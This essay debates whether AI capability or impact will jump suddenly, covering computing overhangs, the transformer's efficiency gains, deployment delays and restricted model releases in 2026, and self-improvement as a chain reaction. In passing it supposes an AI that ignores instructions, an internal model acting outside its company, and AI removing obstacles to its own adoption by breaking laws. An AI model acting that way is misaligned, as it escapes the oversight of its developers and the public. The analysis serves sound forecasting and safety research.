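Human culture may owe its power to one property that animal cultures lack. Many people who expect a sudden takeoff have a similar view of AI. They think general intelligence rests on a few simple ideas, and that AI will stay weak in important ways until researchers find the last one. They expect researchers to have far more computing power by then than the finished design needs, so the system will be very capable as soon as it works.

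People in this debate call the spare computing power an *overhang*. Suppose a laboratory can afford a training run of 10^27 arithmetic operations, and its best design needs all of them to reach some level of ability. If a new idea cuts the requirement to 10^24, the laboratory can train a thousand such systems for the same money, or one much more capable system. If the idea had come when nobody could afford more than 10^24 operations, it would have produced one system at the original level, and further progress would have required more computers.

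AI Impacts argued that an overhang is likely because searching for an AGI design probably takes more computation than training one, and training takes more than running the result. Whoever finds the design will therefore have much more computing power than they need to run it. But an overhang can only enlarge a jump that something else starts, because running a new design on all those computers changes little if it is only slightly better than the old one.

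### Four versions of the argument

The simplest version of the argument is that a single algorithm produces intelligence. AI Impacts collected three reasons for suspecting this. Human intelligence evolved fairly quickly. Playing Go might take nearly all the mental moves that other intellectual work does, apart from some way of handling a wider range of situations. And deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the algorithm. If so, researchers would need only more hardware and some adjustments, which weakens the argument for a missing insight.

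Another version of the argument relies on the universality threshold, beyond which an AI can keep learning by itself. Yudkowsky thought even a crude AI could be formidable after crossing this threshold. Our ancestors couldn't write software, do exact arithmetic or read their own source code when they began to think deeply, but an AI might already have these skills from earlier training. A little generality could then let it use many narrow skills at once.

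Christiano also considered the argument that understanding "clicks". On this view, everything in the world is connected, so an AI might go abruptly from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything. He said he didn't yet understand this argument. Yudkowsky replied that he meant something else, a widely useful core of abilities like the one he thought evolution had come across in humans. He added that many abilities seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. However, GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 and over a hundred times as many parameters, so that click came from scale rather than a new insight.

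A commenter on Christiano's post suggested a more mathematical version. Researchers might be solving part of the problem with an algorithm whose cost grows too fast as the problem gets larger. The fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, shows what a better algorithm can do. The direct method takes roughly *n*² steps for a signal of *n* samples, and the fast one roughly *n* log₂ *n*:

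| Samples | Direct method | Fast method | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 64 | 4 times |
| 1,024 | about 1 million | about 10,000 | 102 times |
| 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion | about 21 million | 52,000 times |

The new method saves little work on a short signal but nearly all of it on a long one. If AI lacks an algorithm like this, the size of the jump in capability will depend on how much computing power laboratories have when somebody finds it.

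### The search for historical examples

Christiano argued in 2018 that technologies had rarely depended on a single insight with immediate, dramatic effects, and that AI applications, the closest comparison to AGI, had depended on such insights relatively little. He also expected developers to give up speed and low cost for generality as soon as the trade was worthwhile. He asked his opponents for historical examples. AI Impacts wanted evidence both that intelligence is an unusually simple invention and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps in progress.

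The commenter who had brought up the efficiency of algorithms proposed a demanding test. A good example should have made it about 100 times faster to solve problems of the size people were already solving. Christiano knew of no such example with a significant economic effect. He wrote that if such cases were common, they would probably change his view a lot, and that even one would change it a bit.

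The organizer of the AISafety.com reading group offered matrix multiplication as an example, where he thought four insights had cut a decade's work to a second. One was Strassen's method, which uses seven multiplications instead of the textbook method's eight and repeats the saving each time it halves the matrix. For a matrix 1,000 numbers across, this makes the calculation less than four times faster, and extra additions use up part of the gain. Christiano replied that the method was slower than the textbook one for every matrix that people could multiply in the 1970s, so the lack of it had not held back large matrix multiplications.

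The fast Fourier transform comes closer to passing, since it reaches a hundredfold speed-up at about a thousand samples. The commenter also listed public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Researchers published this sudden and valuable idea in 1976, but online shopping took off about two decades later. A sudden insight can therefore have large economic effects that arrive gradually, because other technologies have to catch up.

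### AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2

When asked for examples, Yudkowsky gave a list that included human evolution, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

AlphaGo combined neural networks, a search through possible moves, and practice against itself, all of which existed before. Christiano thought the jump in performance was equal to a few years of progress, and he attributed much of it to DeepMind's resources.

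AlphaZero is a better example of a simple general method. It learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, without any human games. Christiano told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating how far it broke the trend. AI Impacts asked whether anybody had been trying hard to build one system that could play several games. If not, a jump in that ability would resemble the many past jumps in features nobody was working to improve.

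Progress within a single training run can be very fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that one version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, improved between hours 15 and 40 of its training from about as good as the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat better than the best. But computers had taken many years to go from beginner to top human level in Go, so people who followed the field had seen much weaker programs first. Neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero had much practical value outside games.

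AlphaFold 2 brought a jump in practical value, at least for biologists who needed the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky thought its many ingredients probably had precedents scattered around the field, and that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. A rival therefore couldn't have matched it by learning one secret, so although the result was surprising, it is a poor example of a single missing insight.

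### What the transformer contributed

The transformer fits the argument better. Older language models, such as *long short-term memory networks* (LSTMs), process text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. A transformer uses *attention* to draw directly on every earlier word and weight each by its relevance. Researchers had already added attention to older networks, but in 2017 a team at Google built a network that relied on it almost entirely.

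To measure the effect of this and other ideas, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with one improvement removed at a time (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They recorded how much more computation each weakened model needed to reach the same loss. Most single changes since the transformer made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. At this small scale, all the tested improvements together, including the transformer, cut computation 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold cut.

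They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 77-fold at the computing levels of 2017. Extrapolating to 2023, they divided the gains since LSTMs as follows:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in computation | Equivalent doublings of efficiency | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
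| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Two innovations supplied 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated a much higher total of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. If small innovations made up the whole difference, the transformer would still account for about 59% of the doublings. Whitfill has argued that the earlier estimate may be about ten times too high, which would leave no difference for small innovations to account for.

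These figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many, and extending the measured trend that far turns a small error into a large one. Researchers have also put much less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data. They cite Patel and Han's 2026 essay *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, whose title suggests a different main cause. They also left out newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

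Still, the results count against the view that AI has advanced only through many small steps. Like the Fourier transform, the transformer helps more on larger problems. It is probably the best answer so far to Christiano's request for an economically important example.

But the gain grew gradually as laboratories trained larger models, and five years passed before ChatGPT made transformers a commercial success. Suppose instead that nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, but laboratories had built the same computers. Computation in notable training runs was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a sudden 352-fold gain would have equalled about 4.2 years of growth (ln 352 / ln 4.1). That is less than half the ten years AI Impacts required in its historical survey, though users would have noticed a huge change.

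An idea that helps only at large scale is also easy to overlook. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better. A missing insight could therefore already be in print but untested at large scale, because such a test is expensive and might fail.

### When the next big idea might come

Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that AGI could be close even if it needs another breakthrough. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted *a* years a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of going another three without a comparable discovery is 9/12, or 75%. For a discovery as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance of going another five years without one is also about 75%. By this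 rule, if AGI needs one more idea of either size, that idea has about a 25% chance of appearing within three to five years.

We can't use the rule to predict whether the next big idea will be the one that AGI needs. But Alexander also argues, without relying on the rule, that laboratories could quickly give a new method enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain. Most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, which laboratories have now done.

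He nevertheless expects progress to continue at about the same rate from wherever large language models (LLMs) stop improving. This doesn't follow from his point about computing power. A new method given several years' worth of computing power within months could go well beyond where LLMs stopped, unless it starts out less efficient than they are.

### A brain-like method on one computer

Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed recent case for a missing insight in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks LLMs will never become AGI. He expects somebody to discover a different method, similar to the one the human brain uses, and to reach superintelligence soon afterwards. He thinks AGI is "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

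Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million similar units, which suggests to him that it runs one general learning algorithm instead of a separate mechanism for each skill. The cortex's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with the same basic brain went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, so he concludes that at least one important learning method is still undiscovered.

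He guesses that a person could train a brain-like AGI on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. If large training runs have grown 4.1-fold a year since 2022, the computation in one 2026 run could train about 280,000 of these AGIs, which would be an enormous overhang.

Byrnes expects that going from a seemingly irrelevant method to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years, even if AI doesn't improve itself. LLMs become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks imitation also limits them. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did. It would be unimpressive until it could use language and reason well, and whatever got it that far would take it beyond human ability with little extra work.

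He also replies to the claim that developers would sell weaker versions first. Any new method has to compete with LLMs, which can already do a lot, so hardly anyone will pay for it until it can do something LLMs can't. Its developers would also need little money for computers, so they could spend their time improving the system instead of preparing it for customers. The commercial success of current AI is good evidence that partly capable AI sells, but it could also leave no market for early versions of its replacement.

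### Whether weaker versions would come first

Greenblatt replied that the first brain-like AI would use computing power much less efficiently than the finished one. He expects somebody with a huge computing cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers would also combine early versions with LLMs, which would make the change more gradual.

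The dispute depends on how fast the new method could match the brain's efficiency. Suppose it starts out needing a thousand times as much computation as the brain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of language models improved 2.83-fold a year. At that rate, matching the brain would take about 6.6 years. To do it in two, researchers would have to improve efficiency about 32-fold a year. Byrnes thinks past rates are a poor guide because the gains came from LLMs' dependence on data and computing power, a dependence brain-like AI wouldn't share. He expects researchers who understand the brain's method in outline to fill in the details quickly from 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

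Greenblatt was not convinced that a simple core leads to fast progress. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern LLMs work, but researchers still needed years to develop them. He also drew a different lesson from AlphaZero, estimating that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. If computation grows 4.1-fold a year, that increase would take roughly two and a half to four years. A laboratory could get there much faster if the spare computers already exist. Greenblatt's slower takeoff therefore depends on the new method needing nearly all the available computing power when it first becomes useful.

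Another participant argued that evolution keeps only changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm must contain many separately useful innovations. Someone replied that this may not help people who copy the finished product. Engineers developed the steam engine from simpler working machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

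Byrnes accepted that brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well, but he doubted that anyone would find the early versions impressive. He also didn't think they would combine well with LLMs. A person who hears something she doesn't understand asks what it means, and he thought she would learn less if she had a habit of imitating it instead. Greenblatt pointed out that people do learn a great deal by imitating one another, and that AI could do so from far more data. Greenblatt's position seems more plausible if developers can adapt the brain's method freely than if the method works only when they copy the brain closely, and nobody yet knows which is the case.

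### What AI's mathematical results imply

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, to explain how a simple core of intelligence could remain undiscovered. When he wrote, nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, and he thought the proof might be elegant. Short proofs do sometimes take decades to find. In 2019 the mathematician Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open for nearly thirty years, and the core of his proof fits on about two pages.

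Recent AI results in mathematics count against part of Byrnes's view. He expected LLMs to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and thought it was unclear how to take them much beyond existing human knowledge. LLMs have since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

If LLMs can find answers that mathematicians missed, they might also find a missing insight about intelligence. Byrnes doubted they would, and wasn't sure it would matter to him if they did, since he was mainly concerned with what happens afterwards. But it matters a great deal for Christiano's argument, because AI that could make that discovery could probably do much other valuable research too. The new method would then arrive in a world that weaker AI was already changing.

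People who think something is still missing can answer that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check every step of a proof, so an AI can make a huge number of attempts and learn from the failures. Software is similar, because programmers can write tests for it. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but Byrnes set the much harder standard of founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. Others think LLMs lack *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving from experience, as an employee does in a new job.

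These answers are reasonable, but they narrow the claim. If an AI can already prove new theorems and write large programs without the missing ingredient, that ingredient isn't needed for much of what people used to call general intelligence. Finding it would then add fewer new abilities at once, unless it also took AI far beyond the human level.

### Signs to look for

The absence of useful brain-like AI tells us little for now. Byrnes expects the new method to look unimpressive until two years before superintelligence at the earliest, and perhaps until the same week, while people who think LLMs are enough don't expect it to matter at all. Other observations would separate the two views better:

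| What to watch | Evidence for a missing insight | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs trained with ten times more computation | Little progress on long projects whose results are hard to check | Steady progress on them |
| Attempts to run a business without human help | LLMs keep failing, even as they prove harder theorems | An LLM succeeds for a year or more |
| The first valuable use of a new method | A small team trains a cheap system that soon beats LLMs at most things | It appears as an expensive addition to LLMs |
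| Studies of where efficiency gains come from, at full scale | One new idea brings most of the gain as soon as laboratories adopt it | Many ideas contribute, or the gain grows over years |

An experiment with language might give an earlier warning. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language created one together. Byrnes points out that an LLM trained without grammatical text wouldn't do the same. If a small AI system created a grammatical language without human text to imitate, it could be worth taking seriously long before it was useful to customers.

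## Checking for delays between building a system and using it

Even if no insight is missing and each new AI is only a little better than the last, the world could still experience a jump, because some systems take much longer than others to go from the lab to everyday use. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* therefore distinguishes how quickly AI's abilities grow from how quickly its impact grows, which depends much more on deployment decisions.

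Suppose system A is ready in month 0, but companies need 24 months to put it to work. A stronger system, B, is ready in month 12 and takes only 6 months to deploy, because it can learn a job with little help. B's effects arrive in month 18, six months before A's. Although the developers saw steady progress from A to B, everyone else goes directly from using neither system to using B.

A system that is ready in month *t* and takes *L* months to deploy has its effects in month *t* + *L*. Effects arrive out of order when *L* falls by more than one month for each month of technical progress. In the example, it falls by 18 months in 12, or 1.5 months per month. If *L* falls by less than one month per month, the effects arrive in order but closer together. At 0.9 months per month, the effects of ten months of progress arrive within one month.

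Christiano expected deployment times to shorten gradually. In a summary he discussed with Yudkowsky, he wrote that current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and AI in between will take an intermediate time.

Intermediate systems aren't enough to keep the effects in order, though. The table adds three of them between A and B, and compares a fall in deployment time over one year with the same fall over three years:

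| Months to deploy | Ready in month (one-year case) | Effects in month | Ready in month (three-year case) | Effects in month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 19.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 9 | 28.5 |
| 15 | 6 | 21 | 18 | 33 |
| 10.5 | 9 | 19.5 | 27 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 | 36 | 42 |

In the one-year case, the strongest system comes into use first and the weakest last. In practice, hardly anyone would finish deploying the four weaker systems. In the three-year case, the systems come into use in the order they were built, but three years of progress arrive within eighteen months. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if deployment times fall slowly as well as smoothly, which becomes less likely the faster AI improves.

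The example exaggerates the danger in two ways. Deployment is gradual, so a few enthusiasts would be using A within weeks and could tell other people what it can do long before it affected the economy. B's short deployment time may also depend on A. A bank that has spent a year connecting A to its records and deciding who is responsible for its mistakes might be able to switch to B in an afternoon, but a bank that starts with B would have to do all that work first. If most of the delay comes from work like this, B can't overtake A by much, because B deploys quickly only where people have already done the work for A.

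Developers may also need to deploy A before they can build B. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that they eventually have to justify the cost of training through sales, and that real-world use produces data for improving later models. A company that would earn nothing from A for two years might not be able to afford to build B after one year, although investors have so far been willing to cover the losses.

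### Regulation and institutions

Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to hold back every AI until one was powerful enough to ignore them. He thought flawless machine translation might come years before AGI, but that many barriers to trade and hiring abroad would remain because they aren't about language. He argued that if governments cared about doubling GDP, they could open their borders and let people build houses, but they don't, and he expected them to stop AI from building houses too.

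If institutions take three years to adopt any AI, however good it is, people see smooth progress three years late. But an AI that could act without anyone's permission would come into use before the systems built in the previous three years. If capability had been doubling every year, that AI would be eight times as capable as anything in wide use. A constant delay makes the jump larger when one system avoids it, though the delay doesn't cause a jump by itself.

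But institutions can move faster when they have a strong reason to. The first Covid vaccines reached the public within a year, while new vaccines had usually taken many years, even though Yudkowsky complained about the slow pace of American regulators during the pandemic. Countries also compete. If one let AI build houses and its economy grew by 20% a year, its neighbours would find their own bans hard to defend. Large benefits would probably shorten the delay, but the change might not be gradual, because a government that lifted a three-year-old ban overnight would let people use three years of progress at once.

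### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect the delays to stay long. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal". They expect AI to have transformative effects, but slowly, "on the timescale of decades", according to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the assumptions behind their view.

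*AI as Normal Technology* divides the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, adds in slides for a talk that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful.

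Faster technical progress shortens only part of this process. Suppose invention takes one year, innovation two and diffusion twelve. If AI cuts invention to a month and innovation to six months, the total falls from 15 years to about 12.6. Stronger AI then has little chance to overtake weaker AI, because it takes almost as long to deploy. But Christiano's prediction that world output will double in four years also looks doubtful if adoption takes decades.

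*The real AI deploys itself* replies that sufficiently advanced AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption. Skilled people can already help a company adopt AI, but there aren't enough of them. Advanced AI could supply as many consultants, salespeople and lobbyists as its developers wanted. They could offer a company free advice and a free one-month trial of an AI workforce. They could also follow the example of Uber, which broke local laws while it expanded and had loyal customers by the time politicians reacted. Copies of an AI can share what they learn, so one copy's experience of a new job could help all the others.

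A commenter replied with essentially Christiano's argument. Before this "real AI" there would be a "Kinda Fake AI", roughly today's AI with another year of uneven progress. Fitting it into a company would take a lot of work, but large companies would find that worthwhile. It would write the first message to a customer, and people would handle the later stages of the sale. By the time real AI arrived, the world would, with luck, have largely adapted to the weaker kind.

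*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* doubts that even very capable AI could remove the obstacles quickly. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies got around the expensive Western way of developing medicines by inventing much cheaper ways to make them, but changing the industry took years of trial and dealing with regulators. If somebody asked an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease, millions of AI agents might trade with one another to build the necessary laboratories and power stations, but they would still have to deal with human biology, property law and the electricity grid. However, this argument assumes that AI will follow instructions, and Yudkowsky mainly fears an AI that doesn't.

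The two sides may also be talking about different systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude "superintelligent" AI from their account of how people and AI will divide work, because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. They could be right about ordinary AI while their critics are right about much stronger AI, which would make a jump more likely. If ordinary AI takes ten years to spread and the stronger kind takes a month, the stronger kind will be in wide use first unless it is developed nearly ten years later.

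### Cheap copies

Copying is another possible source of a jump, because whoever trains the first AGI will have enough computing power to run many copies of it. Suppose training takes 10^27 arithmetic operations spread over 100 days, and one copy needs 10^15 operations a second. The same computers could then run about 116,000 copies at once, so the number of AGIs in the world could go from zero to about 116,000 in a day.

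AI Impacts thought this argument was confused, because new software normally replaces software that is slightly worse. For example, a better audio player can spread to a huge number of computers, but each already has a player that is nearly as good, so the improvement on each is small and people are in no hurry to switch. Similarly, if 116,000 copies of last month's AI are already at work, replacing them with one that gets 10% more done raises total output by 10%. AI Impacts was less sure about the version of the argument based on training and running costs, and thought it might have failed to understand a stronger form of that version.

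The reply works only if people are already using older software that is nearly as good. Computers in 2018 were running nothing comparable to human-level AI, and AI Impacts accepted that such an AI would have spread fast if somebody had developed it then, though developing it would itself have been a jump.

Secrecy can create the same situation even when technical progress is smooth. If a company keeps its models to itself for two years and then releases the latest one, its customers gain two years of progress at once. So does a rival that steals the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and it can immediately run as many copies as its computers allow.

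### Models that most people couldn't use

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it to the public. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, which could use the model to test their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The independent timeline mythos.one lists 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations. It gives 9 June, 63 days after the preview, as the public release date of two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

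Here a delay gave defenders a head start. 63 days is enough for a partner that needs six weeks to fix a flaw and get its customers to install the update, but if the partner needs six months, the flaw will still be there when attackers get similar AI.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably the pair it had just released. Customers got them back 19 days later, on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A graph of the best Anthropic model on sale would show a sudden drop and then a jump that wouldn't appear in a graph of the best model the company had built.

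The steps Anthropic announced on 30 November may lengthen the gap between building a system and using it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry had to slow down enough to build AI safely. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. If Anthropic improves its models for six months before releasing another, its customers will get six months of progress at once.

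Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This delay has a different effect, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't be ahead of the models the public can use. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He reasoned that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months.

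Because these leads are short, people will probably get similar abilities from a competitor within months if only Anthropic pauses releases. If several companies paused together, the public would fall further behind their internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees at both companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their internal models.

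Holding models back can also reduce safety. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra in Asterisk, Narayanan argued that many proposed safety measures would make failures more sudden. When weak models spread first, people can develop defences and strengthen them as the models improve, but nobody will have practised if the first model to spread is very strong. Giving Mythos Preview to the companies that maintain important software partly answers this objection, because they could practise before everyone else got access. A complete pause on releases gives outsiders no such practice.

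### Deployment in stages

Utah has found a way to slow deployment without saving up a jump for later. In a pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how supervision loosens:

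| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The stages depend on the number of patients rather than the time elapsed. With ten patients a day, the AI would reach the last stage in 50 days, and with one a day it would take more than 16 months. A popular service therefore has a shorter delay, but physicians still check the same number of cases. The state can follow the AI's effects as they grow in steps, and can stop the pilot if the early prescriptions are bad.

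This approach suits AI whose mistakes are small and easy to notice. The results of a hundred acne prescriptions help predict the results of the next hundred, but an AI that can break into computer networks might do serious harm the first time somebody misuses it. Frequent updates would also cause problems if regulators made every new version start again from the first stage. At ten patients a day with monthly updates, each version would treat only about 300 patients and never reach the last stage.

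### How far internal models lead public ones

The history of Mythos Preview allows a rough estimate of how long companies have an AI system before they sell it. According to mythos.one, leaked drafts revealed the model's name in March, and Anthropic then acknowledged that it was developing the model. The public got its successors on 9 June. The gap was two months counting from the restricted release, or up to a little over three months counting from the leak.

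Policymakers also assume that finished models exist for some time before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. With a much longer delay, a developer would lose much of its lead when competitors are only a few months behind.

Two to four months therefore seems a reasonable guess for the delay before ordinary releases in 2026. The guess rests mainly on one model and could easily be too low, because a model may work well inside a company for some time before outsiders hear of it. Anthropic's pause could also make the gap much longer. Yudkowsky expected a gap like this before the most dangerous AI, with research prototypes far ahead of anything companies could sell.

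A steady gap doesn't produce a jump. If internal models are always three months ahead, the public sees the same progress three months late. A jump comes when the gap closes suddenly, for instance because a company ends a pause, somebody steals a model, or an internal model begins to act outside the company. The size of the jump depends on how fast AI is improving:

| Gap that closes at once | If ability doubles every year | If ability doubles every four months |
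|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 8 times |

Christiano expected yearly doubling near the human level. At that rate, the present delay of a few months between building a system and using it would hardly matter. If AI research speeds up, the same delay could leave the systems in use much further behind the newest ones built.

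Different groups can also experience the same release very differently:

| Case | Public | Rivals | Governments | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | A small jump in June | Two months' notice of what is possible | The same notice, or more if Anthropic told them earlier | No jump |
| Withdrawal of two models in June | A drop, then a jump back | Less competition for 19 days | No surprise for the American government, which ordered it | No change in ability, but fewer models to sell |
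| Pause on general release | A jump when it ends, unless rivals fill the gap | A jump if they misjudge how far behind they are | A jump unless they can examine internal models | No jump |
| Utah's prescription pilot | Gradual change | Gradual change | Gradual change, with evidence at each stage | Gradual change |

Governments can avoid being surprised without making companies release anything. Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with much the same access to a company's AI as its employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. If they report what they see, officials could follow progress inside the company before its systems are released.

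The developer can also use a new model for research on the next one, which doesn't depend on customers or regulators. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model this way. That is still far shorter than the delay for almost any use in the wider economy, so a strong model could speed up AI research before weaker ones have had much effect elsewhere.

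## Checking whether AI research by AI starts gradually

A developer can use AI to develop the next AI long before the rest of the economy has adapted to it. If AI's contribution to research starts small and grows over years, people will see the change coming. If it stays small until AI crosses some threshold and then grows very quickly, extremely powerful AI could appear soon after systems that seemed to be only useful tools.

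Christiano expected a gradual start, with AI mediocre at improving itself before it became great at it. AI Impacts doubted the feedback argument for a more general reason: few feedback loops ever come to dominate. For example, computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing an overnight explosion in computing power. AI Impacts noted that an AI feedback loop wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. But if growth sped up enough, people would experience something very similar. AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth.

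### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The *multiplication factor*, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the dangers of AI, describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi raised *k* by stacking bricks of uranium and graphite. The pile was only warm while *k* was below 1, but its radioactivity would keep rising if *k* went above 1.

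One neutron leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … neutrons, counting itself. If *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 1,000 when *k* is 0.999. If *k* is 1.001, there is no limit:

| Generations | Total neutrons at 0.999 | Total neutrons at 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,717 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 21.9 million |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | No limit |

Yudkowsky concluded that AI could be mediocre at improving itself only a month, or even an hour, before it became great at it. He thought something similar had happened to humans, who took about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI.

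But the two columns are nearly the same for the first hundred generations. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons per generation doubles after 693 generations. This happens quickly in a reactor because the generations are so short. If each generation of AI improvements took a month, the same doubling would take 58 years. Crossing the threshold therefore causes a sudden change only if the generations are very short or the factor soon rises well above 1.

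A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply pointed out that a reactor has two separate quantities: the amount of uranium, which sets the multiplication factor, and the number of neutrons, which grows explosively. Simple models of self-improvement have only one quantity, intelligence. Extra neutrons don't add uranium to the pile, but an AI that became better at AI research could keep raising its own factor.

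Physicists can also measure how close a pile is to the threshold as they build it, because the number of neutrons rises sharply near that point. One neutron leads to 10 in total when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Fermi's team used such measurements to predict when their pile would sustain a chain reaction.

### People are already doing the research

Christiano gave the main counter-reply in a 2022 discussion with Soares. He argued that AI research already sustains its own growth, because human researchers keep improving AI and its successes attract more money and people. Since AI is joining a process that is already self-sustaining, nothing special has to happen at the point where AI could first sustain it alone.

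Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year. If AI adds 1 unit, then 5, then 20, the total goes from 101 to 105 to 120. When AI's contribution first exceeds that of people, at just over 100 units, progress is only about twice as fast as it would be without AI. Christiano argued that AI should at first improve itself about as fast as people had been improving it. If it were much faster than people, it would have taken over the research earlier.

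This is a good answer if AI does much the same work as human researchers, but it is weaker if AI's contribution depends on skills that are useful only together, because AI might then add almost nothing until it has all of them. Christiano thought the evidence favoured his view, because AI that writes code had learned to use human tools in a human style and seemed likely to reach human level at programming at about the same time as at other tasks.

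Soares said self-improvement was not central to his disagreement with Christiano, and he didn't defend the chain-reaction threshold. He guessed that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes confused it with other thresholds, such as whichever one separates humans from chimpanzees. So Soares could still expect a jump for another reason even if AI's contribution to research grows gradually.

### What happens as AI takes over tasks

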